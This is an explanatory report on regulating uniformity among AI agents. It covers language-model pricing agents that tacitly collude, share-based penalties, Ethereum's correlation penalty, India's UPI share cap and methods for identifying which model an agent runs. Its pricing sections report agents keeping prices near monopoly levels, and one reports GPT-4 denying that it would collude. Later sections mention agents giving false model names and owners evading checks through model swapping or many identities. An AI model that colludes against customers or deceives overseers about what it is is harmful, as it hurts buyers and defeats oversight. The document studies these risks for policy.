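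The loss can be larger in other settings, but Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove that in one model of hiring, welfare never falls below half of the best achievable level when each firm chooses its own source of advice. A regulator would therefore need to estimate the harm from uniformity in a particular market before setting the size of the bonus. The six matrix games can't provide that estimate, because their payoffs were fixed and the agents couldn't leave, change the rules or invent new actions.

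## Pricing agents, and how a check on the leader can help collusion

When agents set prices for competing sellers, customers lose if the agents keep prices high together instead of undercutting each other. Sellers can sustain high prices more easily when they are similar in size, so a charge that holds back the largest seller may make collusion more likely.

Sellers collude in this sense if they sustain prices above the competitive level, even without an agreement. At the competitive level, no seller could earn more by changing only its own price. The other benchmark is the monopoly price, which would give the sellers the highest total profit.

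### Simple programs that learned to keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple learning programs can reach such prices without communicating. Each program repeatedly set one seller's price using Q-learning. It kept a table of estimates of how profitable each price was in each situation, usually chose the price with the highest estimate and sometimes tried another.

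High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the programs may have failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced a trained program to cut its price and watched its rival. The rival cut its price too, and both gradually returned to the high price. Such a response can make a price cut unprofitable. They also found high prices when the sellers' costs or demand differed, and when they changed the number of sellers.

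Economists disagree about what causes the collusion. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) describes another route, in which the programs' profit estimates become statistically linked, so they periodically choose profitable high prices at the same time. Q-learning programs need long training and are easy for competitors to exploit, so businesses had little reason to adopt them.

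### Language models given the same job

Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for 300 periods. Each copy received both sellers' prices over the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit, and they didn't include how customers respond to prices or that its rival was an AI. Each unit cost 1.00, the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92.

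The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. In the "profit" prompt, they repeated that the agent should avoid actions that reduce profitability. In the "undercutting" prompt, they pointed out that a seller usually sells more by charging less than its competitor. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but the profit prompt led to higher prices and almost monopoly profits. In February 2026, they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit prompt. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

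They looked for punishment of price cuts in two ways. One compared each agent's price with both sellers' prices in the previous period. With the profit prompt, an agent charged about 1 cent less after its rival cut its price by 10 cents, and part of that reduction carried over into later periods. With the undercutting prompt, the agent charged only about 0.2 cents less.

These responses are too small to deter a seller that cares only about profit. In this market, cutting the price from 1.80 to 1.70 for one period raises that period's profit by about 9%. A response of the size seen with the profit prompt would later cost the seller only about 3% of a period's profit. Responses to large cuts may be stronger than the average, but the average is not evidence that punishment keeps prices high.

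The other test was to reset a run to an early period and replace the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised prices by about 4 cents on average, while a sentence about undercutting lowered them by about as much. An agent that expects a price war may therefore keep its price high even if its rival would barely react. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' original plans mentioned a price war, so other motives probably matter too.

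### Do different models collude less?

If copies of one model collude because they reason alike, using a variety of models might protect customers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several ways sellers can differ, mostly using an open DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters. They told "patient" agents to value future profits and "short-sighted" ones to maximize only immediate profit.

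| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two patient agents, only one of which sees its rival's past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a smaller version of the same model | 21% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
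| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Prices fell when agents differed in aims, information or type of algorithm, but not when they differed in model size. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one learned to follow it. Five identical agents priced almost competitively, so adding sellers can lower prices as effectively as making them different. Making agents different helped less with a newer model, GPT-5-mini. Two patient copies charged 57% above the competitive level, and the price was still 36% above it when one copy was short-sighted.

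*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) compared models from different companies. Each market had four sellers, a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. Lee used each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, and ran each market 20 times for 200 periods. In the table, a profit of 0% is the competitive level and 100% is the monopoly level.

| Models used by the four sellers | Profit | Average price |
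|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| All Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| All DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| All GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The GPT sellers earned little because their prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers stopped buying. The low profits make the market look competitive, but customers paid more than a monopolist would have charged.

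Mixed markets as a whole weren't significantly less collusive than uniform ones. Only the market with one of each model was clearly less collusive, and the reason is uncertain because that market included GPT, whose prices never settled in the all-GPT market, and Lee didn't test a mixture of the other three. Lee also reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), who had agents choose quantities instead of prices, found about as much collusion between models from different companies as between copies of one model.

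A penalty on the most common model could raise prices. If it had switched two of the four sellers in the all-DeepSeek market to Gemini, the average price would have risen from 1.51 to 1.82. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00, the highest fixed opening price of any model, and stopped lowering its price while it was still high.

The penalty could also keep such a price-raising model in the market. In markets with both Gemini and DeepSeek sellers, the DeepSeek sellers charged slightly less and earned more. Lee's sellers couldn't switch models, but if they had copied whoever earned more, Gemini would have gradually disappeared and prices would probably have fallen towards the all-DeepSeek level. A penalty large enough to protect the rarer model would have prevented this.

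Evidence from a real market is more favourable to variety. As Lee recounts, Assad and colleagues found in 2024 that profit margins at German petrol stations rose when both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

### Why equal shares make collusion easier

A check could also apply to a seller's share of sales, whichever model the seller runs on. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a 2003 report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues explain how those shares affect collusion. Suppose two sellers offer identical products at the same cost. At the high price they earn a combined profit of π per period, and one of them has a share s of the market. A seller's patience, δ, is the value it places now on a euro of profit in the next period, so a patient seller has a δ close to 1.

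If the seller keeps its price high, it earns sπ in every period, which is worth sπ/(1 − δ) in total. If it slightly undercuts its rival, it wins the whole market and earns π once. A permanent price war then leaves both sellers with no profit. The seller therefore keeps its price high only if sπ/(1 − δ) is at least π, which means

δ ≥ 1 − s

The smaller seller is more tempted to cut its price, because it has more customers to win and less profit to lose. With shares of 80% and 20%, collusion requires the smaller seller to have a δ of at least 0.8, while with equal shares 0.5 is enough. If both sellers have a δ of 0.7, evening out their shares therefore makes collusion possible.

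Now add a penalty that takes a fraction cs of a seller's profit, so that larger sellers lose a larger fraction. A seller that keeps its price high retains sπ(1 − cs) per period, while one that wins the whole market retains π(1 − c). The condition becomes

δ ≥ 1 − s(1 − cs)/(1 − c)

| Market shares | δ needed without a penalty | With c = 0.2 | With c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
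| 60% and 40% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.25 |

The penalty makes collusion easier even if the shares stay the same, because it is highest for a seller that has just won the whole market by cutting its price. If the penalty also evens out the shares, collusion becomes easier still. With c = 0.2, going from an 80:20 split without the penalty to an even split with it lowers the required patience from 0.80 to 0.44.

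This calculation is only an illustration and doesn't show how real agents behave. It assumes that products and costs are identical, every customer buys from the cheaper seller, rivals notice a price cut after one period, and the penalty immediately reflects the cutter's new share. If the penalty instead depended on the previous period's share, a seller with half the market would still pay the lower rate while it served everyone. The penalty would then cancel out, and the required δ would return to 0.5. Delay can make a check overshoot, as with viruses that take time to multiply, but here it helps by keeping the penalty from discouraging price cuts.

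A check may also allow more sellers into the market, which makes collusion harder. Without a penalty, n equal sellers need a δ of at least 1 − 1/n to sustain collusion, so the minimum rises from 0.5 for two sellers to 0.67 for three. With c = 0.2, it takes about six equal sellers to make collusion as hard as it was for the 80:20 pair without a penalty.

European regulators seem to agree that similar sizes matter for collusion. Davies, Olczak and Coles (2007) examined 62 candidate mergers and found that the European Commission almost never expected tacit collusion among more than two firms, and expected it only when the two had similar market shares. This is evidence of what regulators believe, but it doesn't show when firms collude.

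Equal shares may also matter less for collusion among AI agents than the formula suggests. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that unequal shares usually reflect differences in cost or quality, and that those differences, rather than the shares themselves, make collusion harder. A penalty that evened out shares but left the differences in place might therefore help colluders less.

Collusion also depends on how often sellers change their prices. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a seller that changes its price daily has a δ above 0.999, so even the 80:20 pair could collude. Shares decide the outcome only if something else makes future profits count for less, such as a long delay before rivals notice a price cut.

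Language models may not follow this reasoning. Fish and colleagues found that prices stayed above the competitive level when one seller had a better product. Telling agents to prefer earlier profits barely changed the average price, although Keppo and colleagues' agents priced competitively when told to ignore the future altogether.

In Lee's markets, prices often stayed high without punishment. After the first 30 periods, Gemini sellers lowered their own price in response to a new undercut only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18%. Equal shares may matter little to agents that rarely punish price cuts. None of these experiments charged sellers more as their share grew, so the effect of such a penalty on pricing agents is unknown.

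### Sharing out a market to stay below a limit

A share-based penalty also gives colluding sellers a reason to divide their sales evenly. Together, two sellers lose a fraction of their profit equal to c times the Simpson index, which is the sum of their squared shares. With c = 0.2, they lose 13.6% at 80:20 and the minimum of 10% at 50:50, when the market looks most varied.

Sellers can also divide a market by product. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) studied language-model agents that chose how much of two products to sell. According to Lee, the agents didn't communicate, but each withdrew from the product that its rival could make more cheaply. If the two products had equal sales, each seller would have half the combined market and the penalty would be at its lowest, even though each product would have a monopoly seller. A regulator could measure shares separately for each product,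 but sellers might then divide the market by region or type of customer. One operator could also pose as several small sellers.

A strict cap on market share, like India's for payment apps, can raise prices without any collusion. Suppose neither of two sellers may serve more than 60% of customers. Each can then count on at least 40% of customers, even at the monopoly price, because its rival isn't allowed to serve them. Each can therefore earn at least 40% of the monopoly profit, or 80% between them. The cap protects the smaller seller partly by removing its reason to compete on price. This effect is weaker if customers can easily turn to a third seller.

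### Rules that reward price cutters

The simplest remedy is to tell agents not to collude, but the evidence that this works is mixed. When Keppo and colleagues did so, two patient copies of GPT-5-mini went from charging 57% above the competitive price to 29% below it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that a written prohibition didn't reduce collusion but an external enforcement system did. Firms that profit from high prices also have little reason to include such an instruction, and a regulator may be unable to verify that they have.

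An online marketplace can instead change what customers see. In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest studied rules that give sellers more exposure when they cut their prices. One rule shows customers only the cheapest seller, and another also takes past prices into account. In theory, such rules can greatly benefit customers even if sellers are infinitely patient and trying to collude.

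The textbook model shows how this is possible. Collusion there depends on the price cutter earning nothing once the price war begins. Suppose the marketplace ensures that the cutter still earns a fraction g of the original total profit in every later period, perhaps by showing it first unless a rival undercuts it by a wide margin. A seller then keeps its price high only if

δ ≥ (1 − s)/(1 − g)

With equal shares and g = 0.25, the patience needed to sustain collusion rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If g is at least 0.5, no amount of patience is enough, because the cutter earns at least as much after leaving the cartel as it did inside.

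Johnson and colleagues simulated pricing algorithms and found that a marketplace may need to consider past behaviour and treat sellers unequally to achieve these gains. Such rules stopped the algorithms from taking turns serving customers and splitting the profits, and prices fell.

In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022) trained a program to find a rule for a marketplace with two Q-learning sellers. Each seller chose among five prices, and the marketplace hid any seller whose price was above a threshold. The program let the sellers adapt to each rule before measuring how well customers did.

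Both of the earlier rules left customers better off than no rule. The one that considered past prices worked better, and the learned rules worked better still. The learned rules led the sellers to charge about 1.24, the lowest available price that covered their costs, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 in the same market without a rule. They also kept both sellers visible, while the earlier rules showed customers only one. A marketplace operator who wants variety as well as low prices therefore has reason to prefer a price threshold.

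However, a fixed threshold fails if costs rise. When Brero and colleagues raised the sellers' unit cost from 1.00 to 1.38 or 1.67, the threshold hid every seller that covered its costs, and customers could buy nothing. A threshold that depended on the sellers' current prices worked much better if its training included random prices, and it still limited collusion at the original cost. The sellers in these simulations were Q-learning programs, so language models might respond differently.

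A regulator could apply the same principle to a share-based check by exempting sales that a seller wins by cutting its price. The penalty would then no longer discourage undercutting. But a rich leader could use the exemption to sell at a loss until its rivals closed, so the exemption should cover only prices above cost.

### When to suspend a check

A penalty on a seller's market share is riskiest when there are few sellers, they are similar and can see each other's prices, and new sellers can't easily enter. A regulator should suspend the penalty in such a market unless tests show that it doesn't raise prices. Penalizing a seller that leads because it charges less also makes little sense, since customers want low prices.

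Such tests are easier with AI agents than with human managers, because a regulator can copy and reset the agents. It could run the sellers' own agents in a simulated market with and without the penalty and compare the prices. It could also force one agent to cut its price, as in the test of the Q-learning programs. If the rivals then cut theirs and later return to the high price, they are probably punishing the cut.

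A lack of punishment wouldn't rule out collusion, since many of Lee's agents kept prices high while ignoring undercuts. Profits can also mislead, as they did in the all-GPT market. Asking the agent is no substitute for a test either, since GPT-4 answered no when Fish and colleagues asked whether it would lead a seller to collude. The best measure is the price customers pay compared with the competitive price, although outside a simulation the regulator would have to estimate the competitive price from costs and demand.

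A check on pricing behaviour would avoid some of these problems. If every seller charges 1.80, a penalty on the most common price favours the first seller to undercut the others. But sellers may also charge the same price because they are competing. The penalty would then push some of them away from the competitive price, so the regulator would still have to know whether the sellers were colluding or competing.

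A check on which models sellers use needs a separate test, because its effect on prices depends on which models are combined. Replacing half of an all-DeepSeek market with Claude would have raised the average price by 5 cents, compared with 31 cents for Gemini. Lee expects the ranking of models to change as companies update them, so a regulator would have to repeat the test after major updates and suspend the check if the new mixture raised prices.

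## Two rules already in force that bear harder on the most common choice

Two rules outside AI give some idea of how companies react when a penalty for popularity costs them real money, which simulations can't show. The Ethereum blockchain automatically penalizes operators more heavily for breaking its rules when many others break them in the same few weeks, but it has never had to do this on a large scale. India has limited the share of payments that any one app may handle, but it has twice postponed the limit for the apps that exceed it.

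### Why one popular program endangers Ethereum

Ethereum is a record of transactions that thousands of computers maintain without a central operator. Participants called validators each lock up a deposit of at least 32 ether (ETH), its currency, and vote on which new blocks of transactions to accept. A block becomes final once validators with two thirds of all deposits have voted for it.

Each validator needs two programs, called clients. The execution client processes transactions, and the consensus client handles the voting. Separate teams write competing clients that follow the same specification, so operators can choose among them.

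*Client diversity*, a guide on Ethereum's website, recommends that no client exceed 33% of the network. If a consensus client with more than a third of the network fails, the remaining validators can't reach the two thirds needed to finalize blocks. If a client with more than two thirds has a serious fault, its users could finalize an invalid record by themselves. To return to the valid one, they would have to accept a penalty or go through a slow and expensive withdrawal.

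### Losing more when others fail too

Ethereum "slashes" a validator that provably contradicts itself, for example by signing two different blocks for the same position in the record. The validator must leave the network and loses part of its deposit in two steps. Under Ethereum's official specification, it first loses 1/4096 of the deposit, or about 0.008 ETH out of 32. The second loss, called the correlation penalty, follows about 18 days later, as *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251* explains. eth2book's *Part 2* gives the formula:

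correlation penalty = min(B, 3SB/T)

Here B is the validator's deposit, T is the total of all deposits, and S is the total belonging to validators slashed within a 36-day window, roughly 18 days on either side of the offence.

| Share of all deposits slashed | Share of its deposit each offender loses | Loss from 32 ETH |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.096 ETH |
| 1% | 3% | 0.96 ETH |
| 10% | 30% | 9.6 ETH |
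| One third or more | 100% | 32 ETH |

The multiplier is three because, as eth2book notes, finalizing two conflicting blocks takes at least a third of validators. Validators who attack the network this way therefore lose their entire stake.

The Electra upgrade made the penalty depend more on what other validators do. Before the upgrade, the flat loss was about 1 ETH, according to Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum*. The old formula also rounded the correlation penalty down to a whole number of ETH, so small incidents cost nothing extra. Now, if Ethereum had a million equal validators and slashed 75 of them, each of the 75 would lose a further 0.007 ETH. The new rules were still in force in late November 2026, when the next upgrade had no date for the main network, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026).

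### A penalty on shared failure

This isn't quite a density-dependent check, because users of the most popular client pay nothing extra while it works. A client's share affects only how much its users lose if they fail together. Suppose every client has a 0.1% chance per year of a fault that makes all its users break the rules. If that happened to a client with 43% of the network, each validator using it would lose its whole deposit, so the expected loss is 0.1% of the deposit per year. For a client with 10%, the expected loss is 0.03%.

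Switching to the rarer client therefore saves 0.07% of the deposit per year. stake.fish's *The State of Ethereum in 2026* puts validators' annual earnings at about 3% of their deposits, so the saving is roughly a fortieth of what they earn. A slight reliability advantage for the popular client could outweigh that saving, just as strategy A takes over when the penalty c is smaller than the payoff gap.

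The penalty also stops rising once one third of the network is slashed. If two clients have 60% and 40% of the network, and a fault in either one makes all its users break the rules, those users lose their whole deposits. The formula therefore gives nobody a reason to move to the smaller client. Because S counts every slashed validator, the penalty can also hurt users of rare clients. An operator who makes an unrelated mistake in the same weeks as a mass failure would lose the whole deposit.

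Penalizing failure has the advantage that nobody has to know which client a validator uses. Ethereum's penalty requires only proof of the offence and the total of the offenders' deposits. By penalizing failure, a regulator of AI agents could also avoid deciding in advance which agents count as copies of one another, although many AI failures are harder to prove than a validator signing two contradictory messages.

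### When clients failed

Most client faults don't lead to slashing, because a validator that stops sending messages hasn't sent contradictory ones. On 4 December 2025, nearly all computers running the consensus client Prysm became overloaded. *Mainnet postmortems*, by Prysm's developer Offchain Labs, explains that other computers had fallen behind and were sending votes that referred to an older block. Prysm repeatedly rebuilt past states of the network to check these votes, sometimes running more than 700 rebuilds at once.

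Voting participation fell to 75%, and 248 of 1,344 blocks were missing. Validators lost about 382 ETH in rewards. But participation stayed above two thirds, so blocks continued to become final and users noticed little. The developers told operators to change one setting, and participation was back above 95% about four and a half hours after the trouble began. If a client with more than a third of the network had failed in the same way, blocks would have stopped becoming final.

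Having several clients gave less protection in May 2023, when similar votes overloaded both Prysm and another client, Teku. Prysm had only about 33% of the network, yet participation fell as low as 30.7%. Blocks stopped becoming final for about 25 minutes one day and about an hour the next. Lighthouse, a third client, ignored the votes and kept working. The number of clients overstated the network's variety because two separately written programs shared a weakness.

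The second interruption triggered a different penalty. When blocks go too long without becoming final, Ethereum starts taking money from absent validators, and their losses grow the longer the delay lasts. Offchain Labs estimates that this penalty took 28 ETH in total. Including missed rewards, the average loss from both interruptions was less than 0.00015 ETH per validator, too little to make many operators change clients.

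In July 2026, developers of the execution client Besu fixed faults that could have destabilized computers running it. Faridi (2026) reports in *Open-Source Ethereum Execution Client Hyperledger Besu Resolves Security Vulnerability* that they published the details only in August, which gave operators time to update. More such faults are likely to be found. Teku's developers usually receive about 100 vulnerability reports a year, and EconoTimes' *Consensys Plans Post-Quantum and AI Defense Push for Ethereum Clients* (2026) says the number has risen sharply as AI has become better at finding flaws.

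### What moved the shares?

Ethereum's execution clients have become more varied, while one consensus client has gained ground:

| Client | Type | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geth | Execution | 84% (January 2024) | 41% (October 2025) |
| Prysm, used alone | Consensus | 28% (January 2025) | 15% (December 2025) |
| Lighthouse, used alone | Consensus | 26% (January 2025) | 39% (December 2025) |

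The figures for Geth come from Blockworks' *Big Geth users are diversifying their clients following Nethermind bug* and *Client diversity*. Those for Prysm and Lighthouse come from Data Always' *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot* (2025) and count only validators that get ready-made blocks through a relay run by the company Flashbots.

All of these shares are uncertain. stake.fish puts Geth at about 50% in 2026. Offchain Labs cites an estimate that Lighthouse had more than 56% in December 2025, and attributes the rise to Prysm's outage. But Data Always saw no meaningful increase in Lighthouse use in about the two weeks after the outage. If an outage does drive users towards the most-used client, it makes the next failure more dangerous.

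The correlation penalty alone can't explain the fall in Geth's share. The multiplier had been three since 2022, yet Geth's share was still 84% in January 2024. That month, a fault in Nethermind, a smaller client, took validators offline for four hours, and people began to ask what would happen if Geth failed. According to Blockworks, 6% of operators switched execution clients within a week.

Coinbase, one of the largest operators, announced that it would start using several clients. According to Cointelegraph (2024), Coinbase said that Geth had been the only execution client to meet its technical requirements since 2020, but that this was changing. Better alternatives may therefore have mattered as much as fear of a penalty. Public campaigns, some of which cited the penalty, probably helped too. In the title of a 2022 essay that *Client diversity* links to, the Ethereum researcher Dankrad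 Feist warns operators that they run the majority client "at your own peril".

No study appears to separate these causes, but Lighthouse's growth in 2025 shows that the penalty isn't strong enough to keep a leading client from gaining share. Operators have also had little experience of the penalty. Spark counts fewer than 500 validators slashed since 2020, out of more than 1.2 million, mostly because of operators' own mistakes. Kiln's undated *Modelling correlated slashing risks on Ethereum* reports that the largest incident before it was written involved 75 validators, too few to incur any correlation penalty under the old rounding.

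### India's limit on payment apps

India's limit caps an app's share directly. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) is a network that lets people pay from their bank accounts through an app of their choice. In November 2020, the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs the network, ruled that no outside company's app may handle more than 30% of UPI transactions, measured over the preceding three months. Banks' own apps are exempt, according to Deccan Chronicle.

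NPCI gave apps already above the limit until the end of 2022 to comply. Shortly before then, NPCI's *Guidelines on volume cap for Third Party App Providers (TPAPs) in UPI* (2022) extended the deadline by two years, citing UPI's present use and future potential. A second extension moved it to 31 December 2026. That announcement gave "various factors" as the only reason, as quoted in Inc42's *NPCI Extends Deadline For 30% Market Cap On UPI Apps Till 2026*.

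By 30 November 2026, a third extension was likely, though NPCI had not decided, according to Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline for UPI market share cap* (2026). The two largest apps were still above the limit:

| App | October 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PhonePe | 47.7% | 45.1% |
| Google Pay | 37.4% | 31.9% |
| All others | 14.9% | 23.0% |

Smaller apps gained eight percentage points without any enforcement. The prospect of a limit may have held back the leaders, or the rivals may have attracted more customers, but we can't tell which from these figures. At its recent pace, PhonePe would take almost 12 years to fall to 30%.

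NPCI's decision partly depends on a proposed fee that merchants would pay on some transactions. Smaller apps could use the income to attract customers. The fee is not yet in place, and in October VCCircle's *India considers delaying UPI payment fee rollout* (2026) reported that the government was considering delaying it by a few months. A person familiar with the matter told Business Standard that having the fee in place would have made the decision on the limit easier, and that another extension would probably be shorter than the earlier ones.

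### Why waiting makes enforcement harder

An app that reaches the limit must stop accepting new users, but its existing users can keep making payments. This avoids disrupting them, but it only slowly reduces the share of an app that is already far above 30%. Even if PhonePe's existing users made no more payments than they do now, the network would have to grow by half before PhonePe's share fell to 30%.

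A faster method would be much more disruptive. To comply at once, PhonePe would have to turn away about a third of its payments. Google Pay is already over the limit too, so other apps would have to take them. With both leaders at 30%, the others would need to handle at least 40% of payments, up from 23% today.

An app at 31% could comply by turning away only about 3% of its payments. Enforcement is therefore least disruptive just after an app crosses the limit, when the case for acting looks weakest. Once many people depend on the app, the harm enforcement would cause them becomes a reason to postpone it again. NPCI also wants more people to use UPI, and closing the most popular app to newcomers could slow UPI's growth.

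PhonePe disputes that its size is a problem. Its chief executive, Sameer Nigam, says that 600 million people have yet to join UPI and that nothing prevents rivals from winning them. Its co-founder Rahul Chari calls the risk to the system "a solved engineering problem" because users can easily replace one app with another. If he is right, an outage at PhonePe would do less damage, but moving customers to other apps would also cause them less trouble. His argument weakens both the case for the limit and the case for postponing it. It also depends on rivals being able to cope if almost half of all payments suddenly moved to them.

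### Automatic or discretionary, graded or fixed

Ethereum's software applies the correlation penalty automatically, but NPCI has to decide when to enforce its limit. Enforcement would anger users immediately, while its benefits might appear only if a leading app failed. The limit also depends on a single enforcer, as the mussels' rivals depended on sea stars.

Automatic enforcement also has drawbacks. If a fault in a popular client made a third of validators contradict themselves, Ethereum would take the entire deposits of operators whose only mistake was choosing common software. They would have about 18 days before the correlation penalty to press for a software change that cancelled it. Nobody knows whether they would succeed, so a very large penalty may be less automatic than it looks. NPCI, by contrast, can openly delay or revise a limit that would hurt the public.

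In theory, a fixed limit would hold PhonePe at 30% however much customers preferred it, if NPCI fully enforced it, whereas a graded penalty fails if it is smaller than the payoff gap. But a fixed limit has no effect on an app at 29% and requires a drastic change from one at 45%. It also gives companies a reason to divide a market so that each stays just below the limit.

A graded charge could begin at a low market share, before any app has to turn customers away. Singh (2026), in *UPI-MDR*, proposes linking each app's share of the new fee revenue to its market share, in a way that supports smaller apps. For example, an app with 45% of payments might keep 55% of the fee on each one, while an app with 5% kept 95%. PhonePe would lose income rather than users, so NPCI would find the rule easier to enforce. The difference might still be too small to change which app people choose.

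A check on AI agents could combine Ethereum's automatic enforcement with a charge that rises with a model's share, and it could start before any model has an entrenched lead. Ethereum can collect its penalty because validators hand over deposits before they begin. Operators of AI agents would also have to hand over deposits in advance, or a company whose agents all failed together might go bankrupt before anyone could collect the penalty.

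## Where the comparison with ecosystems fails

Ethereum can count deposits and NPCI can count payments, but a check on AI agents would have to count strategies, which are much harder to observe. Unlike bacteria or mussels, the owners of AI agents can also foresee a penalty, give one operation many names and decide how many copies to run. Careful designers could deal with several of these differences, but the hardest problem is that a strategy's share of the population doesn't measure the harm it does.

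### Counting strategies instead of species

Biologists can read a bacterium's DNA to find out what it is related to, but outsiders can only infer an agent's strategy from its behaviour. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that on the open internet, no organisation that uses agents can observe how many others rely on the same model.

But newer methods can often identify the model. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) replaces the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots with multiple-choice questions that have no right answer. Models have surprisingly fixed preferences. When asked 20 times to choose a colour of the rainbow, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 always chose blue, while DeepSeek V4 Flash always chose red.

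Other methods use an agent's behavior. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents tasks that tested how they check their work, recover from failures and handle conflicting requirements. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded agents' clicks, scrolls and pauses on websites. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services to study agents that carry out cyberattacks.

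| Study | Accuracy with listed models | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 99% (25 models, ten questions) | Unlisted models, of which it misses about 20% |
| Wang and colleagues | 91% to 99% (24 models) | Unlisted models, which reduce balanced accuracy to about 80% |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Up to 96% (14 models) | Different software around the model, which reduces it almost to chance |
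| Pasquini and colleagues | About 90% (15 models) | Agents that give a false model name |

The software around a model also affected how well Yan and colleagues could identify it. When Claude Sonnet 5 ran in OpenClaw, an agent program that warns the model not to trust outside content, they identified it from ten answers only 67% of the time. With thirty answers, this rose to 96.5%.

Such errors matter less for measuring shares than for charging individual agents. Suppose 750 of 1,000 agents use model A, 250 use model B, and a test is right 90% of the time for both. The test labels 700 agents as A, and a regulator who knows the error rate can calculate the true 750. But if the regulator charged agents by their labels, 75 agents using A would pay too little and 25 using B would pay too much.

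A bigger difficulty is that a model isn't a strategy. Agents on the same model can act differently if their instructions differ, and agents on different models can act alike. Yan and colleagues wanted questions that separate models, so they had no use for one asking which animal is the most iconic symbol of Africa, because all four models in one comparison chose the lion every time. A regulator worried about uniformity would care most about questions like this, where different models give the same answer.

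A virus infects whatever bacteria it can attach to and multiply in, regardless of species. A regulator could similarly group agents by whether one exploit works on all of them, which is how *The Clone Game* measures collision. This avoids arguments about what counts as the same model, but it can only reveal shared weaknesses that someone thinks to test for.

### Giving agents identifiers

A regulator could also require agents to identify themselves. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes an identifier for each running instance, such as a single chat session. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that an ID could link an agent to the sub-agents it creates for parts of a task, but that IDs could be stolen.

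Official systems for identifying AI agents are at an early stage. In February, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). In August, the US intelligence official Doug Cossa said the government had no unified system for identifying agents across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

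An identifier may also identify the wrong thing. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a recent standards meeting where engineers discussed the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it. A check on shares needs to identify both, because the regulator has to know which model each agent uses and how many agents use it.

Owners would have a reason to lie about which model their agents run. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists model swapping, in which an agent runs an altered model under its registered identity, among the threats to such systems. In the two-strategy model, when 75% of agents play A, an A-agent that passes as B saves 0.10 per round. If a regulator tested 5% of agents each round and caught every false claim among them, the fine would have to exceed 2.0, about two rounds' earnings, to make lying unprofitable.

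Identifying agents also creates risks. Flanagan worries that services could use identifiers to link everything a person's agents do, including a job search the person is hiding from their current employer. Yan and colleagues warn that a service that knows an agent's model can choose attacks suited to that model. A registry could reduce both risks by publishing only the number of agents on each model, which is enough to calculate a share-based penalty.

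### One operation with many names

A penalty on each name's share fails if new names are easy to create. Suppose one company runs all the A-agents and divides them equally among n names. Each name then has a share of x/n, so the penalty on each agent is only cx/n, and B survives only if c is greater than nΔ. With c = 0.2, two names are enough for A to take over completely.

This trick is hard to prevent. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that, under any realistic assumptions, one party can pose as many unless a central authority certifies identities. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), no current standard provides a way to count distinct AI agents. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could confirm only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, which would be nearly 90 agents per person.

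Rarity bonuses have a further problem when names are easy to replace. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) summarizes work by Friedman and Resnick, who found that everyone has to distrust newcomers under these conditions. A bonus for rare names instead gives the largest rewards to names that have only just appeared.

The best defence is to count something that an owner can't increase by adding identities. Ethereum adds up deposits, so a group of validators that fail together loses the same amount whether it uses one identity or a thousand. Other resources may be less reliable. *Identity Amortization* (2026) examines what resources an extra identity requires when its owner can share them among several.

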